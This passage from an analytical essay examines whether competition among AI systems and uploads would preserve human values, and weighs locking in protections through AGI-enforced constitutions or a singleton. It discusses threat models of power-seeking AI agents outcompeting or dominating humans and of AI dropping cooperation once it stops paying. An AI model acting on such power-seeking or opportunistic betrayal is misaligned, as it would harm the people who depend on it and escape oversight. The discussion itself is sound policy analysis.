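A rival that starts with the same wealth and spends nothing on welfare has wealth W₀e^(gt) at time t. The final C/g term in the society's formula soon becomes negligible, so the society's wealth settles at a fraction 1 − C/(gW₀) of the rival's, a permanent relative loss of C/(gW₀). If W₀ is 1,000, C is 1 and g is 0.1, the loss is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%.

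The society could get the same result by setting up a fund on the first day. At 10% a year, a fund of 10 units earns the 1 unit that welfare costs each year, for as long as the growth lasts. The other 990 units grow at the same rate as the rival's 1,000. The society is 0.6% behind after ten years, 1% behind after fifty, and still 1% behind after five hundred. If it instead spent a constant 0.1% of its wealth each year, also 1 unit at the start, it would be 39% behind after five hundred years.

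People alive now could therefore live very well from the beginning, provided their consumption doesn't grow as fast as total wealth. If 1 unit is enough to give everyone good food, housing and medicine and as much music as they like, the competition gives them no reason to go without. A guaranteed income with constant purchasing power would be a fixed cost of this kind, but a guaranteed percentage of national income would not, nor would a constant income per person if the population grew as fast as the economy.

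Welfare spending could even rise, as long as it rose more slowly than wealth. If it grows at a rate h that is below g, the permanent loss is C/((g − h)W₀). With the same figures, the loss is 2% if welfare spending rises by 5% a year. After a century of that growth, a constant population would have living standards more than 100 times as high.

The loss isn't always small, though. A society that started with 100 units instead of 1,000 would lose 10%, and one that started with 1,000 but spent 50 a year would lose half. On a similar point, Christiano argued that if people care less than AI systems about the long term, this may give the AI systems a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could cost people much of the potential value of the universe. In this model both can be right, because a loss that never grows may still be very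 large from the start.

Even a 1% loss might matter in a race that the richer side wins outright. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place, and the one with more resources launches each of its probes slightly faster and reaches every target first. This advantage lasts only until both groups can launch at the speed limit. If two societies both grow at 10% a year, the one that is 1% poorer reaches any given level of wealth about five weeks later. Chance events on a journey of billions of years could easily make more difference than those five weeks.

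Most of the people who would have to wait don't exist yet, and would begin their lives later. The delay might even allow more of them to live. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, since computers can do more with the same energy once the universe has cooled. That is a reason to postpone creating vast numbers of digital minds, but the cooling wouldn't benefit people who already have bodies to feed.

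## The case that competition preserves much of what people value

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep their values by setting them aside until the race is over, but they might not have to wait if competition itself favours some of what people care about. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge begins by noting that humans evolved under the kind of harsh competition that is supposed to destroy everything valuable, yet they fall in love and play games. This is awkward for Bostrom and Alexander, because it is hard to see how such competition could have produced people if it always destroyed value.

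Millidge thinks the drives behind human values have obvious uses, and that many other animals share them. Affection keeps an animal close to others who will help it when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead it to try things before it knows what they are good for. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy makes it resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Human societies turned these drives into rules they could teach, such as duty and justice, and eventually into institutions such as democracy. Since groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, he suggests that a society of competing AI systems might invent something similar.

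Millidge also disputes the role of slack, the spare resources that let competitors do things that don't help them win. Alexander thinks present abundance helps protect art and leisure. Millidge thinks slack mostly produces random drift, and that most random changes lead to nothing anyone would value. He is probably right that slack didn't create friendship. But a taste that once helped people compete can now put them at a disadvantage. Someone who loves music because singing once held hunting bands together can still lose her job to someone who never listens to music.

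Millidge's argument could support the claim that competition among machines would produce some minds whose lives are worth living, or the separate claim that it would keep existing humans alive and well. The evolutionary history he cites bears mainly on the first claim, since the process that produced humans did not protect existing species such as the dodo from extinction.

### Why one winner need not take everything

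In Alexander's rat example, every sect ends up foraging in the same joyless way. Millidge doubts that competition usually leads to such sameness. He points out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in fairly uniform water, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He argues that improving any one ability brings diminishing returns and takes energy away from others, and that each new species creates openings for more.

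Another reason is what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. In Millidge's account, the more widely a species spreads, the more all the others gain by specialising against it. Its advantage then shrinks, and types with unrelated strategies do better.

The hawk–dove game, a textbook model of animal conflict, has the same feature. Pairs of animals meet over food worth 2 points. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 2. Two hawks fight, and one gets the food while the other suffers an injury that loses it 10 points, so they average −4. When hawks are rare, they spread because a hawk gets twice as much from meeting a dove as another dove would. When doves are rare, they spread because getting nothing from a hawk is better than averaging −4 in fights. The population settles at 20% hawks, where both types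 average 0.8. Competition never eliminates the doves, although the animals would average 1 if they were all doves.

Carlsmith makes the related point that competitiveness depends on the environment. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. He accepts that even a world of pure power-seekers might stay varied and keep changing, which would make it less bleak than a universe tiled with paperclips.

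Even if frequency-dependent selection produces many kinds of competitor, that gives no reason to expect any of them to have what people value, such as the capacity to enjoy humour. Bostrom's outsourced economy could contain thousands of specialised modules, each thriving in its own niche, and still have no conscious beings in it.

### What cooperation depends on

Millidge gives six conditions under which values like ours could evolve, and discusses how AI systems might change them. He doesn't claim that competition always leads to cooperation.

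| Condition | Why it matters | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | Systems that each want a single thing may have little to exchange |
| Cheating is possible but preventable | Much of morality exists to stop it | Systems that read one another's internal states might leave no room for it |
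| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Longer memories would make reputation count for more |
| Communication | Large groups need it to make agreements | Systems might share thoughts directly, or merge |
| Limited computation | Agents follow general rules because they can't work out every case | A system might calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

Cheating can become unprofitable when traders meet repeatedly and remember how they were treated. Suppose that two traders earn 3 each when both are honest and 1 each when both cheat, and that a cheat who meets an honest trader gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If they will meet only once, cheating earns more. If they expect about ten meetings but never know which will be the last, two honest traders can expect about 30 each. A trader who cheats from the start gets 5 once and then, because the other remembers and cheats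 back, 1 at each of the other nine meetings, or about 14 in all. AI systems that lived for centuries and forgot nothing would have even more to lose by cheating.

Several of the changes Millidge describes would therefore make AI systems better at cooperating than people are. He worries that human values might then lose their purpose. For example, anger at cheats would be useless if nobody could cheat, though he allows that this might be a good thing.

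The condition about computation matters more for whether the cooperators would have anything like human feelings. Millidge regards rules such as "don't steal" as summaries of a calculation that is too long to do every time. A mind that could do the calculation each time might cooperate just as reliably without having values in the ordinary sense.

One commenter on Millidge's talk thinks an agent doesn't need superhuman ability to abandon friendliness once it stops being useful, because people already drop habits this way. As a child, he asked his parents for lifts, and he stopped when he no longer needed them. He argues that someone who is friendly only for the benefits will likewise stop when the benefits end. He cares about friendship that people value for its own sake, which humans evolved to have but a capable AI could do without.

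That is a strong objection to treating friendly behaviour as friendship, but AI systems that can inspect one another might restore some of the link between the two. If a machine can see that a potential partner would betray it whenever the partner stood to gain, it should prefer one that never would. Loyalty that didn't depend on calculation would then be an advantage. It still might not involve any fondness, since a machine could keep its agreements only because it is unable to break them.

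### Whether play and art would survive as signals

Much of what people value has no obvious use in cooperation. Biologists explain the peacock's tail, which is no help in finding food, as a costly signal. Only a healthy peacock can survive with such a burden, so peahens that prefer long tails get healthy mates. Bostrom considers the hope that dancing, wit and poetry work in a similar way. A person who can improvise a funny speech shows that she has a quick mind, and a firm that can pay for a string quartet in its lobby is probably solvent. If advanced minds needed to advertise qualities that others couldn't observe directly, play and art might survive even fierce competition. Consciousness might survive in the same way, if it reliably went along with some quality that others wanted.

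Bostrom finds the possibility hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many of nature's most extravagant displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates because they would reproduce by copying themselves. Second, advanced minds may have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need a funny speech to judge it. Third, a signal can require sacrifice without being worth anything in itself. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies, and gang violence can also advertise strength.

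The auditing argument seems the most damaging because it applies to almost any signal, but it is weaker for art than for watches. An auditor can confirm how much money someone has, but somebody probably has to listen to her songs to find out whether she can write a good one. Songs might therefore survive in an economy that still had customers for them, but this helps little if the only customers are machines buying better mining equipment.

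### Whether efficient workers would be happy

Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario leaves open how the workers would feel. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging this by imagining ourselves in their place. An ordinary person would hate working without a break and never seeing her family, but an upload's owner could adjust the upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, investors would choose the mood that earned them most, so whether uploads were happy would depend on which mood made them most productive.

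Evidence from people alive today gives only weak grounds for optimism. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and others in which their recent feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Perhaps moderate happiness has generally helped people to survive and reproduce, and would continue to do so. But it may stop helping when conditions are very different, for example when people do clerical work in a virtual office instead of hunting and gathering on the savanna.

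Cheerfulness may also be a costly signal. Bostrom suggests that looking happy showed others that a person was healthy, well liked and confident about the future, so evolution may have made people happier than their work alone required. If so, auditing would threaten happiness as well as art, because an employer who could measure exactly how well an upload worked would not need her to look happy.

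Bostrom describes two extremes for workers in an economy of uploads, without predicting either. The best worker might be sullen and anxious, too afraid of mistakes to have ideas of her own. At worst, she would endure decades of exhausting work with no break before death. Or the best worker might be joyful and eager, and the economy could be close to paradise. Virtual scenery costs little, so she could work in a mountaintop palace with a perfect temperature and no insects.

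Hanson is more favourable to this world, which he later described at length in *The Age of Em*. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him comparing people who reject such descendants too hastily to parents who disown a son for refusing to fight in a war, when they haven't first asked whether patriotism is really one of their deepest values. He thinks an upload era might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living, and might be far better at preventing the extinction of civilisation. He allows that someone who has studied such an era closely might still be right to reject it.

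In the discussion below that passage, a participant addressed as Robin, probably Hanson, says that being poor is very different from being a slave. Poor uploads would have to work long hours to survive, but they need never feel pain, hunger or cold, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Someone objects that uploads who enjoyed the view would lose to uploads who thought only about work. The reply is that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is plausible for the scenery, which costs almost nothing, but less clearly true of the enjoyment, because a worker who stops to admire a sunset gets less done.

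Employers might also find it convenient to copy a worker for one afternoon's task and then switch the copy off. *Superintelligence 18* notes that this is in a sense killing a person, and that very short lives might be the most economical for some jobs. An upload might happily agree to this beforehand, especially if she didn't see her copies as herself, but her consent would be little evidence of how a copy would feel when it was about to be switched off.

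Bostrom concludes that people should keep some way to intervene if the uploads' lives turn out badly. He also suggests letting minds choose to die if their lives become permanently worse than nothing. Competition alone wouldn't provide either safeguard, since an employer gains nothing from letting a productive but miserable worker leave.

### Whether the winners would be conscious

Uploads begin as copies of human brains, so many people would expect them to be conscious at first. Competition might then replace them with machines designed very differently. Carlsmith has tried to work out how bad a world would be if selection kept favouring agents that want power and growth for their own sake. He had called these agents locusts, but he came to regret the word because it makes them sound like mindless pests. To succeed, they would need to understand the universe extremely well and solve new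 problems faster than their rivals.

In Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition* (November 2025), Carlsmith says that the power-seekers' world would at least contain "godlike minds", although they might not be conscious. His verdict on that world depends heavily on whether they are. If any agent that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition can't easily eliminate consciousness, because a power-seeker needs those abilities. But if consciousness is a peculiarity of certain brains, a universe full of highly intelligent machines might contain no experience at all.

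Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting AI systems to be conscious. Capable AI systems have to solve many of the problems that human brains evolved to solve. If consciousness helped with those problems, perhaps by letting a mind keep track of its own states, then AI systems might develop it too. On the other side, he imagines someone who doesn't understand flight building a machine that looks like a bird. It has wings and may even flap, but it probably doesn't fly. In the same way, a machine with several features that accompany consciousness in humans may lack what consciousness requires.

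Carlsmith notes that the comparison with the bird isn't quite fair, because developers train AI systems to solve problems and not just to look like brains. But consciousness may be only one of several ways to solve the same problem, or a by-product that never did anything useful.

Consciousness is safe from competition only if it uses no extra resources or if no more efficient design can do the same work without it. An unconscious design that did the same work with slightly less energy would have an advantage, even if consciousness was useful to early humans and most capable minds have it at first.

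Pleasure could disappear even if consciousness didn't. Bostrom thinks a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit description of its goals than with anything like pleasure and pain. Such a mind might be aware of its success without enjoying it. A hedonist would see nothing good in its life, whereas a desire theorist might think it was doing well because it got the power it wanted. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure than about consciousness. He also considers whether efficient design brings beauty, as it seems to in a gazelle, but notes that missiles aren't very beautiful. He compares the whole prospect to nature, which some people love and others think contains far too much suffering.

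Very intelligent minds might at least discover what is truly good, if there are moral facts. In the interview, Carlsmith explains why their intelligence might not be enough. Suppose that being wrong about one small area of mathematics made an agent more powerful. Intelligence would push agents towards the right answers, but strong enough selection for power could still produce brilliant mathematicians who were wrong about that area. The same could happen with morality. Agents might also know exactly what was good but care about it slightly less than their rivals did, which would leave them more time to compete.

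### Whether cooperation protects the weak

Even if every one of these minds were conscious and happy, biological humans might not be among them. The conditions Millidge describes discourage the mistreatment of equals, who can retaliate or find other partners, but they don't give the same protection to someone who can do neither.

The hawk–dove game shows how much the survival of peaceful behaviour depends on an opponent's ability to do harm. If food is worth 2 points and an injury loses 10, doves survive because hawks do each other so much damage. If better armour reduced the loss to 1 point, two hawks that fought would average 0.5 points each, while a dove that met a hawk would still get nothing. Hawks would then do better than doves whatever the mix, and the doves would die out even though they had not changed.

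The most relevant evidence is how humans treat animals. People are exceptionally good at cooperating, and they have used that ability to build factory farms. Carlsmith points out in Forethought's interview that hardly anyone who sees a pig squealing in a slaughterhouse doubts that it is in pain, so ignorance isn't the main reason. People treat dogs much better, largely because they are fond of them. Whether the strong look after the weak seems to depend on what the strong care about, and needing to cooperate with equals doesn't make them care about anyone else.

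Another commenter on the talk points out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but says he doesn't care about any corporation for its own sake. Someone who appears to be Millidge concedes in reply that cooperation may be a common result of competition without involving humans.

Carlsmith answers the argument from human origins with a story about three fish. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized one, which eats it. The middle-sized fish might be grateful to the process that produced it and conclude that it should create a big fish. It would do better to be glad the process got this far and stop it there. Carlsmith adds that the successes of liberal societies, which Millidge cites as evidence that tolerance helps groups compete, cover only a couple of centuries. Markets have served people well in that time partly because laws restrained violence and people had money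 to spend.

General rules might give the weak some protection. If judging each case separately took too much computation, machines might adopt a simple rule against taking others' property, which would cover a retired bus driver's garden as well as a rival's data centre. Adding an exception for humans would take some effort and might make other weak parties fear they would be next. But the rule would protect the garden only while the exception wasn't worth making, and this protection would weaken as the machines got better at calculating or the land became more valuable.

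Millidge's practical suggestions rely on more than competition. He wants developers to make as many AI systems as possible share human values, even if each system gets them slightly wrong, so that a large coalition would have reason to unite against the occasional system whose only goal was making paperclips. This could work as long as no single system is stronger than all the others together. For example, seven systems with 10% of the world's power each could stop one with 30%. Humans would be safe because most of the coalition already cared about them.

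He also suggests connecting human brains directly to the machines so that people could take part in the machines' society. Some of the machines might merge into larger minds, and he hopes that a merged mind would have to offer values that appealed to everyone it wanted to attract. One commenter, however, understands merging to mean that a mind with 1% of the bargaining power gets a 1% say in what the merged mind wants. People who joined late, with slow brains and little to offer, might get much less than 1%.

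## The case for locking in protections, and the case against

If competition won't protect people who are slow, weak or fond of leisure, a society could change what it takes to succeed. Laws and customs already affect which ways of life spread. A brilliant tax lawyer, for example, prospers only where there are taxes. In the paper that describes the mindless outsourcers, Bostrom proposes choosing the rules so that eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious minds with interests worth having, do at least as well as their competitors. He denies that this would mean propping up the unfit, because a society's rules partly determine who is fit in it.

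He assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban on outsourced minds would be simple but expensive. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose that outsourced minds earn 12% a year on their capital, whole minds earn 10%, and each group owns half of all capital. A tax of one percentage point on the outsourced minds would pay for a one-point subsidy to the whole minds. Both groups would then earn 11%, and neither would crowd out the other. Firms would still outsource any task where the advantage was greater than two points, so the economy would keep the most valuable uses of outsourcing.

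Bostrom would restrain only those agents that reduce the resources available to eudaemonic ones. He thinks many unconscious machines could be useful to people, just as bees are, even if they have no interest in human welfare.

### Why markets and single countries might fail

An economist might ask why music and friendship need a subsidy, since people who value them can spend their own money on them, and governments don't usually tax investment to make everyone take more holidays. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough.

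Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold against very powerful competitors. Eudaemonic agents might steal too, but he expects them to lose more than they took because they would be less productive.

Preferences also change. Suppose that in each century 1% of eudaemonic families lost interest in everything but growth, and nobody moved the other way. After 10,000 years, only 37% of the families would still be eudaemonic, even if nobody had taken anything from them. This decline wouldn't happen if equally many families moved the other way, but nothing guarantees that they would.

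His last reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay £100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and that ensuring it costs £10 million, or £10 each. If one person's £10 raises the chance of success by one in a million, contributing is worth only a hundredth of a penny to that person. Each person therefore keeps the £10, and the £10 million isn't raised.

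These problems need different remedies. Courts and police deal with theft, and an endowment funded by ordinary taxes would avoid the free riding. Bostrom's tax on outsourcing is most useful against the change in preferences, because it reduces what people gain by giving up their other interests.

A single country that adopted the policy would grow more slowly. In the example, its economy grows 11% a year while a neighbour with only outsourced minds grows 12%. If the two started equally rich, after 230 years it would have about an eighth of its neighbour's wealth. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could steer evolution for long. The cost depends on the subsidy's design, though. If the country supported a fixed number of whole minds instead of half the economy, its permanent loss could be small, for the same reason that a fixed welfare budget costs little over a long competition.

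Bostrom's singleton could be a world government, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or even a moral code so widely shared that people everywhere enforced it. It could also leave most of life unregulated. He suggests that better surveillance and lie detection might make a singleton easier to form, and that a series of disasters might persuade countries to try. He also sees a long historical trend towards political integration, though a trend among countries on one planet may be weak evidence about colonies thousands of light years apart.

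### How lock-in could work

A singleton would protect eudaemonic agents only for as long as it kept to that purpose, and governments have usually not kept to one purpose for long. Founders die, their successors reinterpret their wishes, and rebels or foreigners overthrow the government. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, would remove most of these causes of change.

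On one definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Value lock-in occurs when all powerful agents end up with values from a much smaller set than had been possible, and are very unlikely to leave that set. Lock-in allows some change. A locked-in economy could go through booms and slumps for ever, provided that nothing else was likely to happen to it.

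Storing values is the easier part. A digital record stays exact for as long as something keeps comparing copies and correcting errors, as Shulman's probes would do with their instructions. But an exact text isn't enough, because people disagree about what texts mean. A court in the year 5000 would have to decide whether "cruel punishment" covers editing a prisoner's memories. The solution is to store a mind that understands the founders' intentions along with the words. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a government that already dominated the world could do this:

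1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI the power to do so, for example by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It keeps copies in many places, so that no fire or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which go on learning, still have the same goals.

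MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their Constitution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions like this could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mainly claim that this is technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to support the institution, and it would have to be strong enough to defend itself against outsiders. After that, they think only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt it.

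A million years is far longer than any human institution has lasted. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce the annual risk to about one in 100 million.

A government could keep power forever even if it started with some risk of losing it. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to become secure for the next twenty, then forty, and so on, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If its leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and halve that chance in each later one, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it fell to a half of the original 10%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, it would approach zero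 but the government would still be certain to fall eventually.

Bostrom's plan for governing distant colonies has the same weakness. He would give every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, and require stricter checks on their descendants as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. But the number of colonies would also be growing, so each colony's chance of defection would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay settling space until its technology was good enough. An AI's values also might not survive repeated redesign of its successors.

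Lock-in is possible without a single world power. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves permanently by building all their military and police AI to uphold a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. A country could also lock in its own laws, and they would last if defence were so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer it. Both methods, like lock-in by a single world power, depend on people learning to read an AI's goals far more reliably than they can now.

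### Making today's mistakes permanent

Leaving the future open can look reckless. MacAskill notes that anyone who values liberal democracy has a reason to prevent a future fascist takeover, just as a fascist has a reason to prevent a return to democracy. People whose labour is about to lose its value have a further reason to want permanent guarantees, because they may never again have the power to win back what they lose.

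Permanent guarantees would preserve any mistakes made by the people who wrote them. The US Constitution, signed in 1787, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment could change that clause before then. If the framers had made the clause permanent and left an AI to enforce it, later Americans who thought slavery monstrous would have had no lawful way to stop the trade. The AI's loyalty to the framers' agreement would have made things worse because it understood that agreement so well.

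In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares a society's values to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is hot. He argues in the book that people today shouldn't impose their judgements on future generations, who will probably understand more, according to Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*. MacAskill still held this view in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, warning against locking in today's best guesses because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

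If good futures are rare, locking in a guess about what is good is even more dangerous. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports his view that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, which people would have to aim at deliberately and could easily miss. That is a reason not to commit to a target they can't yet identify. But waiting may not be safe either, since a society that leaves its future open might also miss the target.

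The choice depends on whether people expect moral views to get better or worse. Suppose that locking in today's values would produce a future worth 40 on some scale, that moral progress could raise this to 100, and that moral decline could reduce it to 0. Waiting could then gain 60 points or lose 40, so on average it is better to wait if progress is more than two-thirds as likely as decline. People who think the spread of rights over the last few centuries came from better arguments will be optimistic, while those who think it happened because governments needed workers and soldiers will worry that the trend could reverse once that need ends.

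Some protections carry a greater risk of error than others. It is hard to imagine future people discovering that torture for entertainment was good for its victims, but a ban on torture could still be mistaken about whom it protects. If it covered only biological humans, an employer could legally torment a conscious upload. If it covered everything that behaves as if it were in pain, it might stop people from switching off machines that feel nothing. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says that nobody currently has the wisdom to make permanent decisions about the rights of AI systems.

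### The power that protection would need

If some values have an inherent advantage in competition, Carlsmith thinks the classic answer is to stop agents with those values from arising or becoming dangerously strong. To do this, a government might have to limit reproduction, space settlement, weapons and even technological progress. This reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children at birth because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

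The comparison shows why this kind of prevention is frightening. Police ordinarily act against people who have done something, but Cronus swallowed his children before they had done anything. A government that waited until a new kind of mind had outgrown its rivals might be too late to stop it, so it would have to act on predictions. Officials could then easily predict that their critics were dangerous.

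Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably need a lot of this restraint, at least against agents that want only power and growth. He worries less about competition between agents who want other things, because they would all gain by agreeing not to waste resources on racing or weapons, while an agent that values the race for its own sake has no reason to agree. But he warns that people tend to compare unrestrained competition with their favourite version of central control, when they may get a much worse one.

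MacAskill expects a world dictator to be worse than an average person given the same power. People who fight their way to such a position are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for pleasure. A dictator also doesn't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him, so he is less likely to correct his moral views.

Technology could make a dictator's rule very stable. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need police, because he could design citizens who sincerely loved him. They would report being extraordinarily contented in surveys. Many desire theorists would have trouble explaining what was wrong with these people's lives, as they do with Parfit's drug example.

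MacAskill argues that even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needed human workers or soldiers. He also thinks the first organisation to build superintelligence might become something like a world government. It would decide whose instructions the AI followed, and its board would probably have the final say wherever the AI's constitution was unclear. A promise to share power later would depend on the board's willingness to keep it.

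MacAskill therefore wants to divide power before anyone has superintelligence. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and companies could train it to refuse to help with coups. Countries that are essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could use that position to bargain for a share of control. In the interview with Wiblin, he argues that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page for January 2026 lists *AGI and World Government*, written with Rose Hadshar, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

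Bostrom recognised the same danger in 2004, writing that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. He considered whether anyone should promote a singleton now to be a separate question from whether people will eventually need one to avoid disaster. This distinction matters because his argument shows only what a successful solution would need, not how often an attempt to create a good singleton would produce a bad one.

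### A world without experiments

A benevolent government might still do harm by stopping people from changing. Bostrom considers protecting eudaemonic agents in the strictest way, by preventing competitors from ever arising. Because checking copies for errors wouldn't stop people from acquiring new goals, a government might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any reorganisation of society. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

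It would also fail unless everyone already had acceptable values, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove the people who would rather multiply than enjoy their leisure. Changing what succeeds would allow these people to stay, because their ambition would no longer let them take over.

Carlsmith compares the less extreme dangers to the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and have little reason to improve. A protected society might stop learning even if nobody forbade it. MacAskill gives one reason why moral progress could stop. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it would end once people lived for ever or chose their children's moral views in advance.

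Stagnation could eventually threaten the protections as well. The departments, companies and AI systems within a singleton would go on competing for budgets and influence even if the singleton had no rival. Officials who were best at winning that competition might gradually replace those who cared about the singleton's original purpose. If the singleton suppressed the competition completely, it would have no easy way to discover which departments had become incompetent. It might then be badly prepared for a new problem, or for aliens who had spent the same period competing.

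Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow novelty and intervene if something became dangerous. This would avoid much of the stagnation, but only if the singleton recognised the danger in time and was still strong enough to stop it. It would also have to watch more closely as it allowed more freedom, which brings back the worry about tyranny.

### Narrower protections

The case against lock-in is strongest when someone wants to lock in a whole way of life. A government could instead lock in a few protections, or lock them in for a limited time.

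#### A guaranteed floor

A guarantee of food, housing, medicine and safety would keep people from becoming worse off in absolute terms. It requires few assumptions about the good life, because people who want very different lives all need these things. It would not stop faster competitors from taking unclaimed stars, so the people it protected might own a tiny share of a universe full of unconscious machines. It would also not help someone whose life was comfortable but dull.

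The guarantee needs a rule about who can claim it, because uploads could bankrupt the scheme by copying themselves. A government could restrict copying or make each upload share its income with its copies, but either rule means supervising reproduction. The floor for existing people is a separate and much smaller cost.

MacAskill warns that the world could begin by agreeing only on some minimal moral norms, and that these could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in. Robots that enforce a right to food could enforce a state religion just as well. Whether protections stay minimal therefore depends largely on who can give those robots new orders.

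#### A ban on locusts

In a discussion with Carlsmith, one questioner suggested allowing every value system except those devoted to growth for its own sake. This would remove the rivals nobody can make an agreement with and leave everyone else free to live as they liked. It would deal with the hardest problem in Shulman's race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts if all the Locusts started out under the same government, but it could not protect anyone from alien Locusts.

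Enforcing the ban would be difficult because good agents have a reason to behave like locusts. While the race lasted, an inspector couldn't tell Shulman's Eudaimonians from Locusts by behaviour alone. The inspector would have to read their minds, or at least the instructions in their probes.

Many agents would also value power partly as a means and partly for its own sake. A founder might start a company to pay for her children's education and come to care about market share for its own sake. Carlsmith sees a general pressure in this direction, because an agent that enjoys gaining power has an advantage over one that merely finds it useful. Lawmakers would have to decide how much ambition is too much, and a government that disliked a successful rival would be tempted to claim that she had exceeded the limit.

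A ban on locusts would leave other threats in place. A company that cares about its shareholders' happiness could still rely on joyless labour, and a dictator who wants to be worshipped isn't a locust. The ban also wouldn't remove the advantage of agents who are willing to lie or exploit others for ordinary goals. Bostrom supports laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, but only alongside his other policies.

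#### A period of reflection

People could postpone the permanent decisions until they understood them better. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has a positive vision of what should follow. He uses "viatopia" to mean a good intermediate state, as opposed to a final utopia. He suggests it would plausibly be a society with very little risk of catastrophe, in which many moral views could flourish, many futures were still possible, and people made major decisions thoughtfully.

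Waiting before expanding into space is the most direct answer to the problem of moral error, and little would be lost if everyone took part. With Sandberg's limit of about 15 billion light years, a century's delay would reduce the volume within reach by roughly one part in 50 million.

If only some people waited to settle space, they could lose nearly all of it to whoever left first. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy and every reachable galaxy beyond. A single group with enough solar power could therefore end everyone else's period of reflection before the others could respond. Within the solar system, a country that captured the sunlight that misses the Earth could have a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and could dominate other countries without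 a war.

For this reason, Forethought proposes agreeing on restrictions on the use of space before anyone can settle it. Governments might agree that nobody may claim resources outside the solar system without international approval, or that limits will begin once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Forethought thinks countries might accept these restrictions fairly easily now, because most of them consider rapid settlement very unlikely. That may also mean they would abandon the restrictions as soon as settlement became profitable.

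Reflection can go wrong even if nobody cheats. With enough control over their own minds, religious zealots could make their faith immune to evidence, and members of a political party could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Bostrom suggests a precaution called a safety pact, in which an upload about to edit her mind first appoints an unchanged copy of herself, who can reverse the edit if she thinks it was for the worse. This protects the upload from accidents but not from her existing prejudices, since the copy shares them.

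A reflective society would therefore need some fixed rules of its own. Prospect's reviewer of *What We Owe the Future* suggests protecting "meta-values" such as reason, reflection and empathy instead of any particular sexual or religious morality. These values aren't neutral, because a community that considers doubt a sin would regard permanent open debate as a victory for its opponents. The reviewer's plan is still easier to correct than a fixed moral code, since it protects the people who might find mistakes in it.

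It is unclear how much anyone can do now to bring about such a society. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls his arguments surprisingly robust and says his proposals should help on average, though many of them may have no effect.

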